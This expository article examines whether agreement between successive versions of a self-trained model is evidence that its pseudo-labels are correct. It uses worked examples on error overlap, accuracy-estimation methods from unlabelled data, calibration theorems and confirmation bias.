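# Agreement between successive model versions as evidence that self-generated labels are correct

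## Self-training, model versions and what their agreement measures

Self-training methods train a machine learning model on labels that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. A label is the answer that goes with a training item, such as the name of the object in a photograph, the solution to an equation, or a judgment that one reply is better than another. Labels that the model produces are called pseudo-labels. Training treats them as correct, but some are wrong, and the basic procedure does not identify which. One proposed remedy is to compare successive versions of the model and trust the labels on which they agree. Whether that trust is justified depends on why the versions agree.

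### The loop

*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the classic procedure. A developer trains a model on a small set of items with known labels, and the model predicts labels for items from a much larger unlabelled pool. A selection rule picks some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, and the developer adds those items to the training set with their predicted labels. The developer trains a new model on the enlarged set, the new model labels the rest of the pool, and the cycle repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining item passes the rule.

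The selection rule matters because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the first model labelled the whole pool at once, the next model would perform identically to the first. With a confidence threshold of 0.95 instead, a photograph that the model classes as a cat with probability 0.97 enters the training set as a cat, while one at 0.70 is left for a later round.

Each round of self-training produces a new version of the model. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), version r − 1 labels the data on which version r trains. A small network first learned from correct examples to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. It then labelled slightly longer sums, adding one digit per round, and reached near-perfect addition at 100 digits without any more correct answers from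 outside. Developers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different steps of a single training run. The same question about agreement applies to checkpoints, on a finer time scale.

### Why developers use it, and why errors matter more

The first motive is the cost of human labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) regards large-scale annotation as increasingly impractical as tasks grow in number and complexity. The second is that people may judge some tasks badly. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that human performance could limit systems that learn from human preferences, and that agents more capable than people would need better feedback than people can give. But a model's own labels are often least reliable on the tasks where human labels are hardest to get. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues,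 2026) makes this point about problems harder than those a model already solves.

Unlike a wrong label in an ordinary dataset, a wrong label in self-training alters the model that will write the next labels. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) introduced the term "error avalanching" for the way small inaccuracies can compound because each iteration learns from the output of the one before. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, identify the model's inability to correct its own mistakes as the main weakness of self-training.

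Shin and colleagues checked the labels in one such loop against the true answers. The task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The model's direct labels were 87.1% correct in the first round and 54.9% in the eighth. The strings also grew longer every round, so the decline cannot be attributed to feedback alone.

Wrong labels do not always do lasting damage, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that a training step adds up the adjustments from many problems and applies the sum to one set of parameters, so errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel. On one small model, randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses destroyed it. On this account, the damage depends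 on whether the errors share a pattern. The result concerns only single updates. Over a full run, training on correct labels still produced the better model.

### Three forms of self-generated label

The oldest form of self-generated label is the class label. A classifier assigns an image or a text to one of a fixed set of categories, and its confident assignments become training data. Ouali and colleagues list image classification, text classification and machine translation among the areas where self-training has worked.

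Answers to mathematics problems don't fall into a short list of categories, so developers label them by majority vote. In the method of Zuo and colleagues, the model generates 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the majority-vote label. Solutions with this answer receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on the same questions without their answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

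Open-ended tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, may have no single correct answer to vote on. The label is then a preference between two answers to the same prompt, and the labelled answers form a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a reinforcement learning stage, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

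In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, one model both writes and judges the answers. It writes four answers to a prompt and scores each out of five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. M0 is the base model. M1 learned from human-written examples, M2 from 3,964 pairs that M1 had ranked, and M3 from 6,942 pairs that M2 had ranked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 20.44% for M3. M2 and M3 are adjacent versions in a strong sense, because M3 learned from M2's judgments.

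### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement (here also called cross-version agreement), which is the share of items to which two versions give the same label. If two versions match on 850 of 1,000 items, raw agreement is 85%. How much agreement to expect by chance depends partly on the number of possible labels. Two versions that guess at random between two equally likely labels will agree half the time, while two random guesses at a three-digit answer will hardly ever match.

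Flip rate measures how often labels change. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in two ways. Across a set of problems, it is the fraction whose majority-vote label changes from one training step to the next, which equals one minus the raw agreement between those steps. For a single problem, it is the fraction of recent steps at which the label changed, so a label that changed at two of the last ten steps has a flip rate of 0.2.

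Rankings need a measure that gives partial credit. Kendall's tau takes every pair of answers and asks whether the two rankings place them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an earlier version ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a later version ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Five answers make ten pairs. Only B and C have changed order, so nine pairs match and one does not, and Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that trains on this kind of agreement, rescales tau as (tau + 1)/2 and calls the result the consistency rate, which is 0.9 in this example.

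Without ties, the consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the rankings match. Two unrelated rankings will average 0.5, so a rate of 0.5 is no evidence of partial reliability. The rate also doesn't show where a swap occurs. Swapping A and B would give 0.9, just as swapping B and C does, but if the training pair consists of the best and the worst answer, only the swap of A and B changes the pair, by replacing the winner.

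### Versions, samples and separate models

Agreement between versions is easy to confuse with agreement among several samples from one version. A model that gives the same answer to a question in 60 of 64 samples is consistent with itself at that moment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways such a vote can fail. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most probable answer, which more samples will fix. Or the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a majority of 15 samples is wrong about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 samples about 98% of the time.

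Agreement between independently trained models differs from agreement between successive versions of one model. In tri-training, as Ouali and colleagues describe it, an item joins one model's training set only if two other models, trained independently, agree on its label. A variant that needs less computation lets the three models share most of their network and adds a constraint that pushes two of them apart. Without the constraint, those two could become so similar that the method would reduce to ordinary self-training. A second model's agreement is useful only if the models differ enough to make errors on different items. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's consistency across its own samples from how improbable its answer is under a second model, and treats the two as complementary.

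Successive versions fall between these cases. They have different parameters, but the later version usually starts from the earlier one's parameters and has trained on its labels. The measures can also be nested. Lin and colleagues produce each label by a vote among samples, then use the flip rate to compare these votes over time.

Even specialists can use the same term for consistency and correctness. Lin and colleagues define "match rate" in one passage as the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct, and elsewhere as the share of samples that give the majority answer. The second can be computed from the model's samples alone, without the true answers that the first requires.

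### What an observer can and cannot see

Consider one problem whose true answer is 12, and two versions that each give a single label.

| Outcome | Earlier version | Later version | Visible without the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12 | 12 | Agreement |
| Both wrong, same label | 15 | 15 | Agreement |
| Both wrong, different labels | 15 | 18 | Disagreement |
| One right | 12 (or 15) | 15 (or 12) | Disagreement |

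An observer without true labels cannot tell the first row from the second. A shared wrong label that persists over further versions is a stable error. Disagreement is more informative because, if an item has only one correct label, it proves that at least one version is wrong. With only two possible labels, the third row disappears, and the versions agree on every item that both get wrong.

The quantity of interest is agreed-label precision, the share of agreed labels that are correct. Suppose two versions agree on 850 of 1,000 items, so raw agreement is 85%. Precision is about 82% if 700 of the agreed labels are correct, but about 65% if only 550 are.

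Other filters without access to the correct answers also let through errors they cannot detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a loop in which a separate model checks each output before it becomes training data. The loop removes the errors that the checker detects and trains on the rest as if they were correct. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that its check measures self-consistency rather than correctness, so consistent errors still enter training.

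### Two readings of agreement

One argument for treating agreement between versions as evidence of correct labels is that real signal repeats while noise fluctuates. Wang, He and colleagues apply this argument to preferences. When two answers are about equally good, the model has no firm basis for ranking them, so small random changes in training can reverse their order. When the model judges one answer clearly better, the order becomes stable. Disagreement between versions then marks the near-ties, and a developer can give those pairs less weight. The argument is plausible and needs no true labels, but it gives stronger grounds for doubting the labels on which versions disagree than for trusting the rest, since a model can also consistently prefer the worse answer.

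On the unfavourable reading, the two versions agree because the new one has copied the old one. Training rewards the new version for reproducing the earlier version's labels, whether they are right or wrong, so successful training produces agreement. Shin and colleagues point out that wherever a new model and its labeller give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so a new model that closely matches its labeller also inherits most of its errors. Majority voting can strengthen this effect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer earns the reward, becomes more likely in later samples and wins the next vote by a larger margin. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a collapsing flip rate as a possible warning sign, and ask whether such models are "merely learning to agree with themselves".

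Signal and copying can both produce agreement in the same run, on different items. They imply different results when the labels are checked against true answers or held-out human labels (human judgments kept out of training and data selection). If agreement reflects signal, labels the versions agree on should be more accurate than labels they disagree on. If it reflects copying, agreement should rise on items the earlier version got wrong, too.

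## What agreement rates reveal about accuracy, in theory

The relation between agreement and accuracy is simplest when every item has two possible labels, such as "city" and "not a city". Two versions can then agree in only two ways: both are right or both are wrong. Write p1 and p2 for their accuracies, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that knowing where one version fails gives no clue to where the other fails. Both are right with probability p1p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so the agreement rate is

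a = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Real models seldom err independently, if only because some items are harder than others. Let c be the covariance of the two versions' errors, which here is the probability that both are wrong minus what that probability would be under independence. If the accuracies stay the same, extra joint errors leave fewer errors for each version to make alone, so the versions are also right together more often, by the same amount. The covariance therefore counts twice:

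a = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + 2c

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same relation from error rates: the agreement rate equals 1 minus the two error rates, plus twice the rate at which both are wrong on the same example.

An observer can measure a by counting matches, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. An agreement rate of 96% fits two versions that are 98% accurate and err independently, or two that are 80% accurate and share most of their errors. It also fits two versions that are 2% accurate, since swapping right and wrong on every item in the first case doesn't change the number of matches.

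Without assumptions about the errors, agreement between two versions sets an upper limit on their average accuracy but no useful lower limit. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Versions that agree on 68% of items can average at most 84% accuracy, and versions that agree on 96% can average at most 98%.

### Two versions that are each 80% accurate

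Error overlap is easier to picture than covariance. It is the probability that one version is wrong on an item, given that the other is wrong on it. When errors are independent, the overlap equals the ordinary error rate.

Suppose two model versions each correctly label 800 of 1,000 items that have two possible labels. If their errors are independent, the second version also mislabels 40 of the 200 items that the first gets wrong, an overlap of 0.2. Both are right on 640 items, and they disagree on the remaining 320. They therefore agree on 68% of items, and 94% of the agreed labels are right. A developer who keeps only those labels cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6% but loses about a third of the data.

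If the overlap rises to 0.9 and the accuracies stay the same, the versions share 180 of the 200 errors each makes. Both are right on 780 items, and they disagree on only 40. Agreement is 96%, but only 81% of the agreed labels are right, barely more than the 80% without filtering.

| Error overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreed-label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
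| 0.2 (independent) | 640 | 40 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 100 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 780 | 180 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% |

Both versions are 80% accurate in every row. When accuracy is fixed, the labels they agree on become less accurate as agreement rises. If agreement climbs from 68% to 96% during a run, the versions may have become more accurate, in which case nearly all the agreed labels are now right, or their errors may overlap more, in which case the agreed labels are less accurate than before.

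The filter also works only if the versions are better than chance on the items in question. Suppose the 1,000 items include a hard group on which each version is right only 40% of the time. Even with independent errors, the versions agree on 52% of that group, and only 31% of the agreed labels are right, so filtering makes the group's labels less accurate. A set with 80% overall accuracy can easily contain such a group.

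### The gap between agreement and accuracy

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked out exactly how far agreement can differ from accuracy in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. In their setting, a developer estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data by comparing its predictions with those of a second model, the checker. Let e be the checker's error rate and s the error overlap, defined here as the share of the checker's errors on which the model is also wrong.

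Accuracy and agreement both count the items that the two models get right together. Accuracy also counts the items that only the checker gets wrong, a share of e(1 − s). Agreement instead counts the items that both get wrong, a share of es. In the two-label case the difference is therefore

accuracy − agreement = e(1 − s) − es = e(1 − 2s)

In the example, the error rate e is 0.2, so accuracy is 80%. If the overlap s is 0.2, agreement is 68%, which is 12 percentage points below accuracy. If s is 0.9, agreement is 96%, which is 16 points above accuracy. Agreement equals accuracy when s is exactly one half and overstates it when s is higher.

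Since s lies between 0 and 1, the difference can never exceed e in either direction. A checker that errs on 1% of items will therefore give an estimate within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, however much its errors overlap with the model's. A previous version of the same model usually errs about as often as the model itself, so this limit offers little protection in self-training.

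Chen and colleagues illustrate the identity with four items whose true labels are −, −, + and +. The model's labels are −, +, − and +, and the checker's are −, +, + and −. Both are right on the first item and wrong on the second. Only the model is wrong on the third, and only the checker is wrong on the fourth. The model's accuracy and the agreement rate are both 50%, because e and s are both one half.

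The example shows that agreement can match accuracy even when the checker is badly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not correspond to how often it is right. This checker gives every label with full confidence and is right half the time. The example also shows that the agreement rate can be a perfect estimate of overall accuracy while agreement is useless for picking out correct labels, since the two models agree on two items and one of those labels is wrong.

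Chen and colleagues' practical method deliberately lowers the overlap. It finds items where a group of checkers disagrees with the model, gives those items labels that differ from the model's, and trains the next group partly on them. The new labels need not be correct, because they only have to keep the checkers from repeating the model's mistakes. The method therefore uses self-training for the opposite purpose from the loops described earlier. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs, one form of the method estimated a standard network's accuracy with an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 38.8 when the network's own average confidence was used as the estimate.

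### More than two possible labels

With more than two labels, two models that are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong label. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove bounds rather than an equation. In terms of overlap, accuracy minus agreement lies between e(1 − 2s) and e(1 − s). The difference equals the lower bound when joint errors always match, as they must with two labels. It equals the upper bound when joint errors never match, in which case every label the models agree on is correct.

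For cases in between, let m be the share of joint errors on which the two wrong labels are the same. Accuracy minus agreement is then e(1 − s − sm), so agreement overstates accuracy once s(1 + m) exceeds one. Suppose the two versions that are 80% accurate with an overlap of 0.9 now choose among ten possible labels for each item. If each version picks its wrong labels at random from the nine incorrect options, m is one ninth. The versions then agree on 80% of items, and 97.5% of the agreed labels are right. If the later version repeats the earlier one's wrong labels, m is one. The versions then agree on 96% of items, and 81% of the agreed labels are right, as before.

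A large set of possible answers makes it unlikely that versions will agree on a wrong answer by coincidence, but it does not prevent one version from copying another's errors. It also helps little when one wrong answer is especially easy to reach, such as the result of a common arithmetic slip, because versions can then make the same error independently.

### Solving for accuracy with three classifiers

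A third classifier supplies the equations that two cannot. Assume again two labels and independent errors. The first formula in this section rearranges to

2a12 − 1 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1)

where a12 is the agreement rate between classifiers 1 and 2. Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknown accuracies. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

(2p1 − 1)² = (2a12 − 1)(2a13 − 1)/(2a23 − 1)

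Suppose the observed agreement rates are 74% for classifiers 1 and 2, 66% for classifiers 1 and 3, and 62% for classifiers 2 and 3. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so classifier 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The agreement rates would be the same in either case, because reversing every label from all three classifiers doesn't change which labels match. Platanios and colleagues rule out the negative root by assuming that each classifier is better than chance.

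Independence is the harder assumption. Suppose three versions are each 80% accurate and every pair has an error overlap of 0.9. Each pair then agrees on 96% of items. The formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.92, which puts accuracy at about 98% instead of 80%. This is almost exactly the highest accuracy possible with 96% agreement, so the formula overstates accuracy by nearly as much as the data allow when the versions share their errors.

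A classifier's accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of whole numbers, so *Streaming Algorithms for Evaluating Noisy Judges on Unlabeled Data* (2023) argues that independence has failed on that set if the formula gives an irrational square root. The square root of 0.92 is irrational, so it fails this test. But classifiers with no tendency to share errors will also show small accidental correlations on most finite sets, so failing the test does little to distinguish a harmless correlation from an overlap of 0.9.

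### Estimating many raters at once

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the general problem, with any number of observers whose reliability is unknown. The true labels are also unknown, so the method starts with provisional ones and uses them to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to reliable observers. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) points out that this procedure is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best.

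Jaffe and colleagues' own method avoids the search. They code the two labels as +1 and −1 and tabulate the covariance between each pair of classifiers' predictions. If the classifiers err independently once the true label is fixed, each entry off the table's diagonal has the form

covariance of i and j = (1 − b²)(2πi − 1)(2πj − 1)

Here b is the difference between the shares of the two classes, and πi is classifier i's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. Each entry is the product of one number belonging to i and one belonging to j, so a list with one number per classifier determines the whole table. Standard matrix methods called spectral methods recover this list. When the classes are equally common and each classifier is equally accurate on both, the relation reduces to the three-classifier formula.

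Covariance is more useful than raw agreement when one class is rare. Two classifiers that label every item "no" always agree, but their covariance is zero, correctly indicating that they are uninformative. The method can also estimate b from the covariances of triples of classifiers, and its errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of items. To fix the sign, it still needs more than half of the classifiers to be better than random. Jaffe and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, pairwise statistics of this kind cannot in general recover every type of error.

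Platanios and colleagues allow for dependent errors by treating the joint error rate of every subset of classifiers as a separate unknown. Four classifiers then have 15 unknown error rates, but the agreement rates supply only 11 equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. They choose the solution whose joint error rates are closest to what independence would predict.

One test used NELL, a system that learned to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and beverages. Its four classifiers used different evidence: a phrase's spelling, the adjectives found with it, the verbs found with it, and other surrounding words. Assuming strict independence among three of them gave estimates that missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some estimated rates were impossible. The method that relaxes this assumption, applied to all four, missed by 0.5 points and ranked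 the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. Its estimates were less accurate for classifiers that matched story passages to brain scans, missing by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

The NELL classifiers' errors were far from independent. On average, the joint error rate of a pair differed from the independent prediction by about eight times that prediction. Because the error rates were often low, the overlap could still be moderate. If two classifiers each err on 5% of items, joint errors at nine times the independent rate give an overlap of only 0.45. The method's success therefore shows that it can cope with moderate overlap among classifiers built on different evidence, but not that it can cope with an overlap of 0.9. For the three versions above, it would return the same 98%, because a fully independent solution fits their agreement rates exactly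 and the method selects an independent solution whenever one fits.

Adding more versions does not necessarily improve the accuracy estimate. Suppose an ancestor model is right on 80% of two-label items, and each later version keeps the ancestor's label on any given item with probability 98%, independently of the other versions. The later versions are about 79% accurate, any two of them agree on 96% of items, and their error overlap is about 0.91. Their predictions have the same statistical pattern as those of 98%-accurate classifiers with independent errors, but with the ancestor's labels in place of the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method and the spectral method would therefore both estimate each version's accuracy at about 98%, with three versions or with thirty, when 98% is actually how often each version matches the ancestor.

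The same obstacle arises when models give scores instead of labels, as they do when judging open-ended answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that disagreement among judges measures only how far their scores spread around their average, while a shared error shifts the average. For example, if two judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the expected disagreement (the mean squared distance from the average score) and the error variance of the average are both 0.5. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected disagreement drops to 0.05 while the error variance of the average rises to 0.95. The paper concludes that the judges' scores cannot reveal such a shared error without an external anchor or further assumptions.

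Several methods add outside information. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) replace the 2014 paper's equations with a probabilistic model of the classifiers and the hidden labels, and report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add logical constraints between categories. Nothing can be both a city and an animal, so if one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one is wrong. Such a constraint can expose an error that every version shares, if the error violates it.

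Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, borrow a technique that epidemiologists use for diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists. It needs only two classifiers, run on two populations in which the positive class is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent observed frequencies, and the six together match the six unknowns: two false positive rates, two false negative rates and two base rates. The technique assumes that error rates are the same in both populations and that the classifiers err independently given the true label, so it too fails when a model version copies its predecessor's errors.

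### The route through calibration

Another line of work infers accuracy from agreement without assuming that errors are independent across items. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, to train the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training. The share of new items on which the two runs disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong. In principle, two runs with equal error rates can disagree on any share of items from zero to twice that rate.

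For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they measured the following averages.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

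The disagreement rate is close to the error rate in every row, but it is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Runs on different data disagreed slightly more often than they erred, while runs on the same data disagreed about three percentage points less often than they erred, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match with a theorem. If the network is trained many times, some fraction q of the runs will give an item a particular label. The collection of runs is calibrated if, among all the items for which that fraction is q, the label is correct for a share q of them. The theorem is that if the collection is calibrated on the data, the expected disagreement between two runs equals their expected error.

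In the two-label case, suppose 90% of runs label a group of items "cat" and 10% label them "dog". Two runs picked at random disagree on such an item with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. By calibration, 90% of these items really are cats and 10% are dogs, so the true label behaves like the prediction of one more run. A random run gets 10% of the cats and 90% of the dogs wrong, for a total error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Disagreement and error are also equal for every other split between the two labels, so they are equal across the whole dataset.

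Among the same items, two runs are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 9%. Each run has an 18% error rate, so half of its errors overlap with the other's. With two labels, calibration guarantees that this overlap averages exactly one half, the value at which agreement equals accuracy in Chen and colleagues' identity. Some agreed labels are still wrong at this overlap. In the earlier table, one agreed label in eight is wrong at 80% accuracy.

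Calibration is never perfect, but Jiang and colleagues also prove that the difference between expected disagreement and expected error cannot exceed a measure of calibration error. The bound is loose. For runs that differed only in data order, it was about 10 percentage points, while the actual difference was 3.3.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, a developer must know that the runs are calibrated on it. Checking this requires true labels, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept the point in the published version of their paper, though they suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

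Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theorem, which makes it look less surprising. The expected disagreement is the error rate that the collection of runs would have if its own probabilities were correct. The theorem requires a strong form of calibration, which means that those probabilities are correct.

They tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same categories from another source. Calibration worsened as they included items with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the items where a developer most wants it. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, but the calibration measures did not explain this relationship.

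*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, also found much worse calibration on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of everyday objects. Yet predictions based on agreement had a higher rank correlation with actual performance on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926). Agreement can evidently rank performances correctly without calibration. However, rank correlation does not measure how close the predictions are to the actual accuracies, and it would be the same if agreement overstated every accuracy by 16 points.

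All of these results concern separately trained runs. The theorem compares two independent draws from the same training procedure, and the 18% disagreement in the proof depends on that independence. If the second run copied all the first run's labels, disagreement would be zero but the error rate would still be 18%. Calibration of the whole collection would not prevent this, because it does not constrain how two particular runs are related.

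Disagreement between two networks can still track their error when they share a starting point. Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Disagreement approximately tracked error in all but three combinations of training and test style. But both networks in each pair went on to learn from true labels, and neither learned from the other's predictions. In self-training, the later version learns from the earlier version's predictions, which makes their errors overlap more.

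## Why repeated training on a model's own labels raises agreement

Self-training raises agreement between versions even when nobody selects for it. If a model labels a set of items and then trains on all of those labels, it already gives every item its training label before the first training step. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that there is then "no incentive for the model to change" unless the training procedure supplies one.

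Suppose the model labels 1,000 items and gets 600 right. A new version identical to the old one fits all 1,000 labels, so agreement is 100% while accuracy is 60%, and further rounds will change neither. The same would happen if accuracy were 95% or 5%. Every model is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning that training it on its own labels leaves it unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues show this for two kinds of label. A hard label records only the chosen class. For example, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an item's features and uses the sign of the sum as the label. Doubling all the weights doubles every sum, which can lower the training loss without changing any sign. The loss can therefore keep falling while every label stays the same, on new items as well as old ones. A soft label records a probability, such as a 70% chance that a photograph shows a cat. The standard loss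 for this label is lowest, at 0.61, when the new version also gives 70%, and rises to 0.76 if the new version gives 90%.

Regularisation, such as penalties on large weights or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), can make a model change even when it trains on its own labels. A regularised network may be unable to fit every label, and the developer hopes that the labels it fails to fit are the wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A network first learned from correctly labelled upright digits. It then labelled the same digits rotated three degrees further each round, up to 60 degrees, and trained on those labels. With 2,000 images, accuracy at 60 degrees was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without. With 20,000 images it was 87.4% and 55.1%, so more data did not replace regularisation. The unregularised network still did better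 than the original classifier, which scored about 30%. Real training does not stay exactly at the fixed point, perhaps because the usual training procedure has a mild regularising effect.

Regularisation doesn't guarantee improvement either. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which one round of self-training doubles the classifier's loss even though the data do not change.

Image researchers call the practical form of this problem confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) describes it as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in it and tends to make the network resist later changes. The paper's main remedy was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. On CIFAR-10 with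 4,000 correctly labelled images, mixup cut the error rate from 11.40% to 7.16%. With only 500, the error rate was 32.10% even with mixup, and Arazo and colleagues had to guarantee a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every training batch.

### Agreement on trained items and on fresh items

When a new version trains on the previous version's labels, its agreement on those items is partly a result of the training itself. A large enough network can memorise even random labels, so it could reach 100% agreement on those items without learning anything general.

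Agreement on items kept out of that round is more informative. A version that had only memorised its training labels would match its predecessor on fresh items about as often as chance. If the two versions match on 88% of fresh items, well above chance, the new version has learned something that carries over to them, but it may be a mistaken rule. If the earlier version labels every animal photographed in snow a wolf, the later version can pick up that rule and apply it to photographs that neither has seen before. Testing on fresh items therefore excludes agreement due to memorising but still includes agreement due to an inherited rule. In the fixed-point case, agreement is also 100% on fresh items.

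Published agreement figures differ in whether the model has already trained on the prompts being compared. In the CREAM experiment, Wang and colleagues divided about 21,000 prompts equally among the rounds, so the two versions they compare rank answers to prompts that neither has yet used in preference training. Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method trains the model on the same questions many times, so a falling flip rate on those questions partly measures how well the model has learned its own earlier labels.

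### A convergence theorem without correct labels

Wang and colleagues also prove that iterative preference training converges. Their theorem covers a general procedure that alternates between two steps. The labelling step holds the model fixed and gives each pair of answers the preference label that minimizes the loss. The learning step holds the labels fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the loss.

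Write θt for the model's parameters after round t, zt for the labels, and L for the loss. The labelling step cannot raise the loss, because keeping the old labels was an option. The learning step cannot raise it either, because keeping the old parameters was an option. Therefore

L(θt+1, zt+1) ≤ L(θt, zt+1) ≤ L(θt, zt)

The loss never rises and cannot fall below zero, so it must converge. This holds whether or not the labels match the true preferences.

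Suppose the model prefers the worse of two answers by a margin of 1 on DPO's scale. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the label repeats the model's preference and 1.31 if the label is correct. The labelling step therefore picks the wrong label. If the learning step then widens the margin to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. Measured by the loss, this is progress, but the next version will prefer the same wrong answer more strongly.

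The theorem shows only that the loss converges, so the labels and parameters may keep changing. The chain of inequalities also requires the same pairs of answers in every round, but in practice each new version writes new answers, and the loss on those can be higher. Wang and colleagues don't treat convergence as evidence of accuracy. They note that a model's own preference labels may be wrong, and their method addresses this problem.

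A more elaborate theory also leaves open whether the model's answers are correct. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a model that rewards each answer according to the probability the model already gives it. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. But they define failure as giving a probability of at most one half to the model's own most likely answer. At or below that threshold, a model that writes its answer by always choosing the most likely next word can miss its most likely answer. The guarantees therefore concern how firmly a model settles on an answer, and a model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99 counts as a success.

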